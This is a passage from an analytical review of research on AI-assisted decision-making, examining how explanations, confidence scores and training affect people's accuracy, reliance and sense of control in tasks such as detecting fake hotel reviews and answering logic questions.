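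A good score for reliance doesn't show how much control the person keeps. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* defines the appropriate level of reliance as the one that gives the best expected result. On the hotel reviews, a perfectly rational decision-maker who had both the person's answers and the machine's would do only slightly better than one who always followed the machine. By this standard, almost always following the machine would be close to ideal, even though it would leave the person almost nothing to decide.

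### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes the feeling as an immediate, unreflective sense of being the one who acts. The judgement is an explicit conclusion about who caused what. Questionnaires measure the judgement, usually by asking people to rate how much they felt in control or caused an outcome.

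Researchers often measure the feeling of control through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and the event it causes as closer together in time than they were. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the interval. Researchers treat an underestimate as a sign that the person felt responsible for the tone.

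*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* provides some support for the method. As the level of automation rose, people's interval estimates grew step by step, and these changes were strongly associated with their explicit ratings of agency.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people press a key, after which a computer voice said "left" or "right" and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. Participants chose the direction with the arrow keys in some rounds, and in others they pressed the spacebar and the computer chose at random.

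The 47 people in the analysis underestimated the interval between their key press and the voice, but not the interval between the voice and the character's movement. By this measure, called intentional binding, they felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome. Whether they had chosen the direction made no significant difference to the binding. But when asked directly, they mostly said that they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and that they hadn't if the computer had chosen it. Their questionnaire answers therefore reflected their actual control over the outcome, while intentional binding did not. *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018) also used both measures in one experiment, varying how many keys people could choose from and whether the result matched the key.

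Intentional binding is also a poor fit for classifying hotel reviews. The intervals in these experiments last well under a second, whereas reading a review takes much longer. A moderator who clicks "deceptive" and sees the screen change may feel strongly that they caused the change. The measure would then show that they felt responsible for the click, even if they had copied the answer from the machine.

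Questionnaires are easier to apply, but people's reports of control can be wrong. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they are not, and can lack the feeling when they play a central part in causing an outcome. Some influences can also strengthen the feeling. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people saw cues too briefly to notice them before pressing a key. They reported more control when the cue was compatible with their response, although it did not make them respond faster. The effect may not carry over to predicted labels, because people can see them. But if a label makes an answer come more easily, a moderator might feel more in control while having less influence.

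A token power to intervene can also make people more comfortable with an algorithm. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites research in which people became less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its output, even slightly. A company could therefore win its moderators' approval by giving them a control that changes the output very little.

People's feelings of control partly reflect how much they contribute to a decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared people's responsibility as calculated from a theoretical model, as measured from their behaviour and as they felt it themselves. People felt more responsible when the theoretical value was higher, and in one analysis their measured responsibility explained about half of this effect.

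Outside classification, people may mean something broader by agency. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots daily. Many felt more capable of shaping their lives, and the chatbots' errors did little to discourage them. One participant kept using a chatbot after it failed to produce a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting. Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more agency may not lead to material effects. Their participants were describing what they could accomplish, and people can feel more capable in this sense while leaving many individual decisions to the machine.

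### A simple model of handing over decisions

A simple model can provide a baseline for judging whether an explanation improved accuracy without reducing the person's control, which none of these measures does. The calculation below needs only the published results, but neither Lai and Tan nor the later studies make it.

Suppose that a person copies the machine's label on a share p of the reviews, chosen without regard to whether the label is right. They judge the rest exactly as they would without help, with accuracy h. Their overall accuracy is then

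accuracy = pa + (1 − p)h = h + p(a − h)

Each decision the person hands over raises expected accuracy by the gap between the machine's accuracy and their own. As p goes from zero to one, accuracy rises in a straight line from the unaided person's level to the machine's.

The follow rate makes it possible to estimate p, after allowing for coincidental agreement. Let m be the share of unaided answers that happen to match the label. If the person's errors and the machine's are independent,

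m = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a) = (0.511 × 0.87) + (0.489 × 0.13) ≈ 0.51

All the handed-over answers match the label, and so does a share m of the others. The follow rate is therefore p + (1 − p)m, which gives

p = (follow rate − m) / (1 − m)

For the label with a heatmap, p is (0.787 − 0.508) / 0.492, or about 57%. The model predicts an accuracy of 0.511 + 0.57 × 0.359, or about 71.5%. Actual accuracy was 72.5%. The same calculation gives the following results for the random heatmap and for every group that saw true information about the machine.

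| Help | Share handed over | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 28% | 61.0% | 61.9% | +0.9 |
| Label and random heatmap | 46% | 67.6% | 69.3% | +1.7 |
| Label and similar examples | 49% | 68.6% | 69.7% | +1.1 |
| Label and heatmap | 57% | 71.5% | 72.5% | +1.0 |
| Label and accuracy statement | 59% | 72.1% | 74.6% | +2.5 |

Adding the heatmap to the label raised the estimated share of decisions that people handed over from 28% to 57%, but hardly changed how far they were above the model's prediction. With the accuracy statement, people handed over about as many decisions as with the heatmap, but did better.

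This suggests that an explanation softens the tradeoff between performance and agency only if it makes people more selective about which labels to follow, and so lifts accuracy above the line that handing over decisions would produce. A test of this should compare the explanation with the label alone, which was already 0.9 points above that line.

The real heatmap did not pass this test, but an explanation that did might produce results like these. Suppose people with a heatmap were still right 72.5% of the time but followed only 70% of the labels. They would have accepted about 74% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Under the model, the share handed over would be 39% and the predicted accuracy would be 65.1%, so their accuracy would be more than seven points above the line.

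Schoeffer and colleagues' work supports the reasoning behind the test. They show that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more recommendations, and that when two interventions affect accuracy equally, one can raise the follow rate while the other lowers it. They therefore want researchers to report reliance and accuracy together.

### What could break the model

The one-point difference for the heatmap is too small to conclude much from. With so few judgements on wrong labels, it could easily be due to chance.

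The assumption of independent errors matters more. The same reviews may mislead both people and the machine, in which case people's unaided answers would match the machine's label more than 51% of the time. At a match rate of 55%, the predicted accuracy for the heatmap group falls to 70.0%, putting the group 2.5 points above the line. The group with only the label would then be 3.3 points above it, so the heatmap would still show no advantage. A match rate below 51% would make the heatmap look better. Researchers could measure the rate by comparing the labels with the answers of the group without help, which judged the same 320 reviews without seeing the labels.

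The model also assumes that people judge the remaining reviews no better than they would without help, but an explanation might improve their own reading. People who saw the heatmap without a label were right 57.6% of the time. With that figure in place of 51.1%, the estimated share handed over falls to 52% and the predicted accuracy rises to 72.9%, slightly above the actual figure. Under this version of the model, the heatmap slightly improved people's own judgments, but there is no sign that it helped them choose which labels to follow. A label could make people's own judgments worse if they read less carefully once they have seen an answer.

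People may treat the label as one clue among several, instead of copying it on some reviews and judging the rest themselves. In that case, 57% is the amount of copying that would produce the same follow rate. The figure is also a group average, so it doesn't show how participants differed. Everyone may have copied the label on a little over half of the reviews, or 57% of participants may have copied every label and had no control, while the others ignored the labels and had complete control. Follow rates for each participant would help to tell these possibilities apart.

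Finally, neither the model nor the follow rate can detect thinking that leaves the answers unchanged. Someone who values agency for the sake of accountability could reasonably care about such thinking even if accuracy stays on the line. But they would need evidence that it happened, such as the reasons people gave before they saw the label.

The test is also hard to pass on this task, because people who do no better than chance at judging reviews have little basis for doubting a particular label. So although the heatmap failed, an explanation might still pass with people who had first learned what the highlighted words mean.

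## Teaching people the machine's patterns before they decide

In the first hotel-review experiment, people had to interpret the highlighted words while judging each review. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) instead used a tutorial to teach people the machine's patterns beforehand. This training might help them judge reviews more accurately on their own, with less need to see the machine's label and no loss of control.

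### What a highlight leaves out

Lai and colleagues distinguish between using machine learning to emulate people and using it to discover new patterns. Recognising objects in photographs is an example of the first, because people's answers define what is correct. A system that detects fake reviews instead learns from facts about who wrote them, so it can find patterns that people have never noticed. People could learn something new from explanations of these patterns, but these are also the patterns they find hardest to interpret.

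The word "Chicago" is an example. All the reviews are of Chicago hotels, and people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city where a real guest would mention specific places. Highlighting "Chicago" doesn't explain this, even if the colour shows which label the word counts towards. Without the reason, readers can't tell when the clue will fail. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might be part of a specific comparison.

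### The tutorials

One tutorial was a page of six guidelines from earlier research. They contrasted mentions of a husband or a holiday with details of the room, and gave other clues, including that deceptive reviews use more superlatives.

The other tutorials used ten example reviews. Participants guessed whether each review was genuine, then saw the correct label, the machine's label and the ten words with the largest weights. Words that counted towards "deceptive" were in red, and words that counted towards "genuine" were in green. The machine happened to be right about all ten reviews, so the examples gave people no practice in spotting its mistakes.

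Lai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples. The simplest was to pick them at random. The second, an existing method called SP-LIME, aims for coverage. It gives each word j an overall importance,

importance of word j = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

where Wᵢⱼ is the size of the word's weight in review i, or zero if the word is not among that review's top ten. The method then looks for the ten reviews whose highlighted words have the greatest total importance, counting each word once. It adds one review at a time, always the one that contributes most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

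The third method used spaced repetition, because people remember material better when they see it again after a gap. It counted a word only if the word appeared in two chosen reviews at least three places apart. A final tutorial showed the guidelines both before and after the spaced examples.

### Experiment 1: judging without help

The 480 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, 80 in each group. After the tutorial, they judged 20 new reviews with no highlights or labels.

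| Training | Accuracy | Found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Examples chosen for coverage | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Examples with spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Spaced examples and guidelines | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the guidelines and the random examples produced a significant improvement over no training. The tutorials did not differ significantly from one another, so selecting the examples carefully brought no detectable benefit. The guidelines did about as well as the examples, and people who received guidelines finished the whole session in 14.5 minutes on average, compared with about 18 to 19 minutes for those who saw examples.

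Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why the gains were small. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why particular words were highlighted, and seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason" for the words. The four who had only the guidelines complained that there were too many to remember.

People's ratings of the tutorials were a poor guide to how useful the tutorials were. Random examples got the lowest rating, but the people who saw them were the most accurate. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) likewise found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. In newer work on fake reviews, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues interviewed people about how they judge reviews, then had a language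 model write explanations in those terms. The 166 participants in their evaluation rated the written explanations easier to understand than highlighted words and more helpful for deciding. These ratings should be treated with caution, since an explanation that matches how people already think may be least useful where their intuitions are wrong.

### Experiment 2: help after training

Lai and colleagues then gave another 480 people the guidelines and spaced examples, and varied the help these participants had while deciding. The follow rates come from Lai's thesis, which reprints the study.

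| Help while deciding | Accuracy | Followed right labels | Followed wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | – | – |
| Uncoloured highlights | 57.8% | – | – |
| Coloured highlights | 70.7% | – | – |
| Coloured highlights and label | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines available | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and accuracy statement | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

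Uncoloured highlights did not help, even though the tutorial had shown people which words indicated which label. Coloured highlights raised accuracy by 10.3 points over no help. Adding the machine's label, the guidelines or the accuracy statement did not raise it significantly further. Lai and colleagues conclude that trained people can do well with coloured highlights alone, and so keep more agency because they do not see the machine's label.

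The full set of help was 3.3 points better than coloured highlights alone. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it may still be real, since groups of 80 could easily be too small to confirm it.

The follow rates are somewhat encouraging about whether people catch errors. People who saw the label and coloured highlights accepted right labels 16.4 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5.3 points for untrained people with the uncoloured heatmap. Much of this difference probably reflects their better unaided judgement. If they had copied the label on 41% of the reviews, as their follow rate implies, and judged the rest on their own with 60.4% accuracy, the difference would have been about 12 points. People who also saw the accuracy statement accepted more right and wrong labels, but overall follow rates did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw a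 label.

Lai and colleagues also saw hope for complementary performance because 26 of the 320 people shown coloured highlights (8.1%) outscored the machine on their 20 reviews. But luck strongly affects scores on so few reviews. Someone who is right 72% of the time would outscore a machine that is right 86.3% of the time in about 9% of 20-review sets if the person's errors were unrelated to the machine's. The chance is lower for someone whose answers partly follow the machine's, but these high scores are still weak evidence of unusual skill.

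### Experiment 3: simpler and more accurate models

The last experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%) but has no simple list of word weights. Lai and colleagues obtained highlights from BERT in two ways. The first was LIME, which fits a small linear model to BERT's behaviour around one review and uses that model's weights. These weights can be positive or negative, so the highlights could be coloured. The second used attention values, which indicate how strongly BERT draws on each word. These are never negative, so the highlights had no colour. Half of the 480 participants first studied ten spaced examples, and no participant saw a label while deciding.

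| Highlights | Accuracy without training | Accuracy with training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, coloured | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT with LIME, coloured | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT attention, uncoloured | 54.1% | 58.2% |

People did better with explanations from the less accurate model. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the model being simpler and therefore easier to understand. Training helped in every case.

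*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) supports this view with another experiment on hotel reviews. Participants edited reviews to make a classifier, BERT, less confident in its label. Some saw explanations in the training phase, but nobody saw them in the test. In the test, people who had practiced without explanations lowered BERT's confidence by 9.2 points on average, and those who had practiced with LIME explanations lowered it by 6.1. Those who had practiced with highlights and lists of telltale words from a linear model trained to imitate BERT lowered it by 23.6 points. People may therefore learn more about a complex model from a simple imitation of it than from the usual explanations of the model itself.

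### Reading the label from the colours

There is a less flattering explanation for the success of the coloured highlights. A linear classifier's label depends only on whether the sum of its word weights and a constant is above or below zero. Suppose that a review contains four words with weights, that positive weights count towards "deceptive", and that the constant is zero. The weights here are invented:

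| Word | Weight | Coloured highlight | Uncoloured highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +1.2 | darkest red | darkest blue |
| bathroom | −0.9 | dark green | dark blue |
| my | +0.6 | light red | light blue |
| floor | −0.4 | palest green | palest blue |

score = 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.5

The score is above zero, so the machine's label is "deceptive". Anyone who notices more red than green can work this out without reading the review or knowing why "Chicago" matters. They can't work it out from the blue shades, because four words can point in 16 combinations of directions, and with these weights eight give "deceptive" and eight give "genuine".

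Real reviews contain more words, but only ten are highlighted. If the highlighted words added up to 0.5 and the remaining words and the constant added −0.7, the total would be −0.2 and the label would be "genuine", even though most of the highlights were red. So the colours do not always reveal the label, but they can make it fairly obvious. In Lai and colleagues' printed example, seven words are red and three are green, and the machine's label is "deceptive".

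Hase and Bansal warn that when people try to predict a machine's output, many explanations "directly reveal the output", a problem researchers call label leakage. To avoid it, they explained some cases and tested people on others. On movie reviews, none of their five kinds of explanation clearly helped people predict the output. Arora and colleagues took the same precaution. People who had seen the linear classifier's word weights in training guessed its labels correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not.

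An explanation that leaks the label may still be good. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that people's own written explanations give away the label about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another. Leakage mainly makes it hard to tell what an explanation contributed. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) shows that this can badly mislead researchers who use language models in place of human readers. In its anonymised tests, an explanation that only named the predicted category outperformed every real method.

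The results are consistent with people relying partly on the colours. Training with spaced examples raised accuracy by 8.7 points when people had coloured highlights from the linear classifier, but by only 3.3 points, which was not significant, when they judged reviews without help. The tutorial may have taught people more about using the colours than about the reviews. Experiment 3 also fits this explanation. Accuracy was highest when the highlights showed actual terms in the machine's sum, lower with LIME's approximation, and lowest with attention, which does not show which label a word supports. Under the simple model of handing over decisions, the group with coloured highlights was as accurate as we would expect if they had copied the machine's label on 40% of reviews. For the group that also saw the label, the figure is 46%.

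None of this proves that people copied. Better judgement could produce the same accuracy, and untrained people with the same colours reached only 64.1%, so they can't have been adding up the colours very well. Coloured words also let people reject part of the evidence, which a bare label doesn't allow. A reader who sees that "Chicago" is part of the hotel's name can discount that word and keep the others. To test whether people copied, researchers could blank out the text and leave only the coloured blocks. If people were just as accurate without the text, they would be working out the machine's label from the colours rather than judging the review.

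Until someone does this, the claim that people kept more agency is unproven. The screen did not show the label, but we can't infer from that how people decided.

### Evidence that people have learned

A convincing test of whether people have learned the machine's patterns would have them judge new cases without help, some time after training, and compare them with people who had the same practice but no explanations. It would also include cases where the machine's pattern does not hold. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* runs a similar test on language models, which apply patterns from Chicago reviews to hotels in other cities. Of the three tutorial experiments, only the first compared trained and untrained people judging without help, and it tested them immediately, on reviews of the same hotels.

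Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* that people can learn from an explanation if no recommendation comes with it. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. For each nutrition fact, they answered one question before getting help, one with help and one afterwards. Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as roughly the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved.

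People who saw a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right (0.206 against 0.189). Answering first and then seeing the recommendation and explanation did not help either (0.121 against 0.157). People who saw only the explanation learned more than those in the comparison condition (0.342 against 0.138), and a second sample showed the same pattern. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most.

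These explanations also gave away the answer. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat, and sees avocado in one meal, has nearly been told which to choose. But to reach the answer, they have to use a fact that will also apply to the next meal. People who compare red with green on one review get nothing they can use once the colours disappear. So what people must do to reach the answer may matter more than whether the explanation gives it away. However, the experiment's simulated AI was always right, and the questions were easy to explain in a sentence, unlike the clues to a fake review.

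Later studies mostly agree that ready-made answers teach little. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), AI help raised people's accuracy while they had it, but afterwards they were no better than before, whether they had seen explanations or only predictions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who lost access to AI did worse in arithmetic and reading comprehension, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it, particularly if they had used it to get direct answers.

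*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of explanations from those of recommendations. In two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants, people later did better on their own if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had given them the next move. This is only a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask for the next move.

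Two other studies show that withholding the recommendation isn't always necessary. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. Some saw the AI's choice with all the reasons for it. Others saw why that choice was better than the one many people would make, such as pilates instead of resistance training for a woman who also wants flexibility. The second group improved more at choosing alone and was no less accurate with the AI's help. The study measured only short-term learning.

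In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help during training were more accurate later, even without it. In the second experiment, AI help with earlier diagnoses also made novices more accurate on later ones they made alone. He, Li and colleagues reason that novices can work out the pattern themselves from examples when each scan comes with an answer that is usually correct. Working out the pattern may be easier with a visible growth than with the wording of a review.

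Novices who had AI help during training shared more mistakes with one another than novices who had it only while making diagnoses. Having a second doctor check the first would therefore be less useful to a hospital if both had learned errors from the same machine.

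## Explanations when the person and the AI are about equally accurate

In the hotel-review experiments, people could become more accurate just by copying the machine more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that the same was true of most research that seemed to show explanations helping people decide. They examined eight earlier studies, including two on hotel reviews, and in none of them was a person with AI help more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. In one study, people predicting house prices were off by $331,000 on average without help and by $232,000 with a model's help. The model alone was off by $200,000, so if accuracy were all that mattered, the best design would have left the person out.

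In the simple model of handing over decisions, copying the AI's labels at random raises accuracy only if the AI is more accurate than the person. If the two are equally accurate, people can improve their accuracy only by choosing well which labels to follow.

### The matched experiment

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. The third used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The researchers ran a pilot to measure how accurate people were without help, then chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate.

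| Task | Test cases | People alone (pilot) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| Logic questions | 20 | 67% | 65% |

Participants learned the correct answer after each case. On the reviews, they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they were right more than 90% of the time or a dollar if they exceeded 95%. A participant who always copied the AI, which was right 84% of the time, could not earn the larger bonus.

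For each task, one group of about 100 people worked alone. The other groups all saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most also saw some form of explanation:

- Confidence only: no explanation.
- One explanation: reasons for the AI's answer. For reviews these were highlighted words, and for logic questions a written argument of one or two sentences.
- Two explanations: reasons for the AI's answer and for its second choice. In reviews, words for the other label appeared in a different colour.
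- Adaptive: one explanation when the AI's confidence was high and two when it was low. The dividing line for reviews was about 89%.
- Expert-written: for reviews, a researcher picked the most convincing phrase for each label, and participants saw these phrases adaptively. All the explanations for logic questions were of this kind, because no automatic method available at the time produced reasonable ones.

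On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. On every task, every assisted group was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, so the experiment produced the complementary performance that earlier studies had not.

No form of explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing them only the AI's confidence, on any task. On beer reviews, people who saw one explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from confidence only (p = 0.24). The expert's phrases did no better than the AI's highlighted words.

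Copying beer labels at random could never have raised accuracy above the AI's own 84%, so people must have chosen fairly well when to follow. The adaptive condition shows how confidence could have helped them choose. Of the 25 beer reviews on which the AI was more confident, it got one wrong. Of the other 25, it got seven wrong. Someone who copied the AI on the first half and judged the second half at the usual unaided accuracy would be right on

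(0.5 × 0.96) + (0.5 × 0.82) = 0.89

or 89% of reviews, the same as the actual average. The match is partly luck, since people may also find the AI's doubtful cases harder. Still, a number beside the label can raise accuracy above that of either partner while leaving the person to judge half the cases alone. Some participants did work roughly like this. Of the 90 who mentioned using confidence in a sample of written answers, 27% described a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI.

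Explanations added no detectable benefit in this experiment once people knew how confident the AI was. Every assisted group saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would improve on a label alone.

### Right advice and wrong advice

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw one explanation were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The heatmap had the same effect on hotel reviews, but there the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

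Showing reasons for the second choice weakened both effects. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may not get to the end. The adaptive explanations were meant to combine the advantages of the two kinds of explanation. With them, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Bansal and colleagues point out that people still had to spot the errors the AI made with high confidence, and that doubting an answer is not enough to know the right one.

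Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, one explanation raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough that participants learned to be wary. In the written answers, 30% of those who judged books described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions. However, the AI was wrong about only eight book reviews, so the result might not hold for other reviews.

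The written answers also suggest why explanations had so little effect. Among people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used highlights to read faster, which may be useful but makes it easier to miss whatever the AI missed.

Later experiments found similar patterns with other kinds of help. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting passages did not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several interfaces with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Its figures imply that people accepted 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, making them about 64% accurate. The richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

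### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues found a more favourable result for explanations on one of two tasks in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The less favourable result came from visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece that completes a pattern in a grid of shapes. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's prediction.

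Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. The explanation did make them surer of their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their certainty was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation didn't help them when the AI was wrong, as they were right in 33.7% of those cases both before and after it.

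These puzzles do not meet Bansal and colleagues' standard of matched accuracy. In a second experiment, the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten, while people without help were right only 24.6% of the time. Accuracy with help ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, and always copying the AI would have given 60%. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether people saw the AI's answer alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option.

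For the other task, 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues picked the questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six. A different group of 20 students received each kind of help.

| Help | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
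| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations were right significantly more often than every other group, and they were the only group to beat the AI. Compared with the group that saw only the AI's answer, their gain consists of

0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 16 + 8 = 24 points

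Two-thirds of the gain in accuracy came from people accepting more of the AI's right answers, and one-third from correcting more of its wrong ones. An explanation that helps people do both makes them more accurate by making them more selective about which answers they accept, as its designers hoped.

Even so, students failed to correct 52.5% of the AI's errors. In some of these cases, they may have rejected the AI's answer but chosen another wrong one.

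The evidence is also limited. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong answers, so a group had only 80 chances to correct the AI. Students who saw the language model's explanations corrected it 38 times, and students who saw only its answers corrected it 22 times. If all these judgements were independent, the margin of error on this 20-point difference would be about 15 points either way. The true margin is wider because each student made four of the judgements and everyone faced the same four errors. The paper also reports identical test results for accuracy and error correction, so one may be a mistake. Finally, no students answered the logic questions without help. They might have done as well alone as with the explanations, in which case the explanations would only have undone the harm caused by the AI's wrong answers.

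Bansal and colleagues' logic questions showed no such benefit, perhaps partly because the explanations were written differently. Those for correct answers came from a test-preparation book, and a researcher wrote the ones for wrong answers in the same tone and at similar length. Readers had little chance of spotting a flaw in two polished sentences. Cohen and colleagues reused these explanations, and students who saw them scored only 55.5%. When a language model explains a wrong answer that it chose itself, the faulty step may be easier to see, though no experiment here tested that directly.

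The confidence scores that explanations were compared with were also less informative in the newer study. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted their review classifiers' confidence to reflect how often the classifiers were right. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions, so students could not have learned much from its confidence about when to doubt it.

### Persuasive reasons and unwelcome reasons

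A fluent argument might make people follow an AI without helping them judge whether it is right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this by varying how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants used facts about a person to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

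None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. The only clearly significant increase in how often people followed the AI was with the neutral explanation, compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people did not find them convincing. An explanation therefore doesn't need persuasive language to make people defer to the AI more.

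Many of the additional predictions people followed were wrong. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time on these tasks, so following it one percentage point more often, regardless of whether it was right, would have raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points. That gain disappears if the additional predictions people follow are mostly wrong. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations (22.5% and 23.8% of the two groups) than when they saw the prediction alone (30.0%), but this difference was not significant.

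People also care about reasons for their own sake. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people answered a questionnaire about their values and then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

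When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the third adviser in 40% of cases, more than any other, and the one that matched both their values and their favoured option in 31%. They may have wanted an argument against their inclination, if it started from premises they shared. This result is more encouraging about what people want from explanations than the experiments on whether people follow advice suggest.

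However, the preference did not carry over to new tasks in which the adviser might draft a message or act for them. People also declined to use any adviser more often as its role grew, from 12% of cases when it would only give advice to 38% when it would act on their behalf. The study can't show whether reasons improve decisions, because these dilemmas have no correct answer and Park and colleagues did not record whether anyone changed their mind. They also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have preferred the other one.

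### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld, two of Bansal and colleagues' co-authors, later proposed a reason why so many explanations fail (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the machine's reasoning.

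Their main example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way through but gives no explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution is slow but checking one is fast.

Highlighted words in a film review can show which phrases led the AI to label the review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to know whether the label is right. The same kind of explanation can be enough to check the answer to a question such as where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source settles it.

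If people could check the AI perfectly, they would accept all its right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves. If they were as accurate on those cases as on any others, their accuracy would be

accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

With perfect checking, accuracy on the beer reviews would be 0.84 + (0.16 × 0.82), or about 97%, compared with the 89% that people achieved. Even a poor AI could help. In Fok and Weld's hypothetical example, a person who is 80% accurate would reach 82% by perfectly checking the answers of an AI that is only 10% accurate.

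A person who checked this well could also follow nearly every label and still keep control, because they would catch any wrong label.

Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier work. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow checking and there was no complementary performance. In five, the explanations allowed checking and there was complementary performance. The other three, which include Bansal and colleagues' tasks, showed complementary performance that may not have come from the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as checkable.

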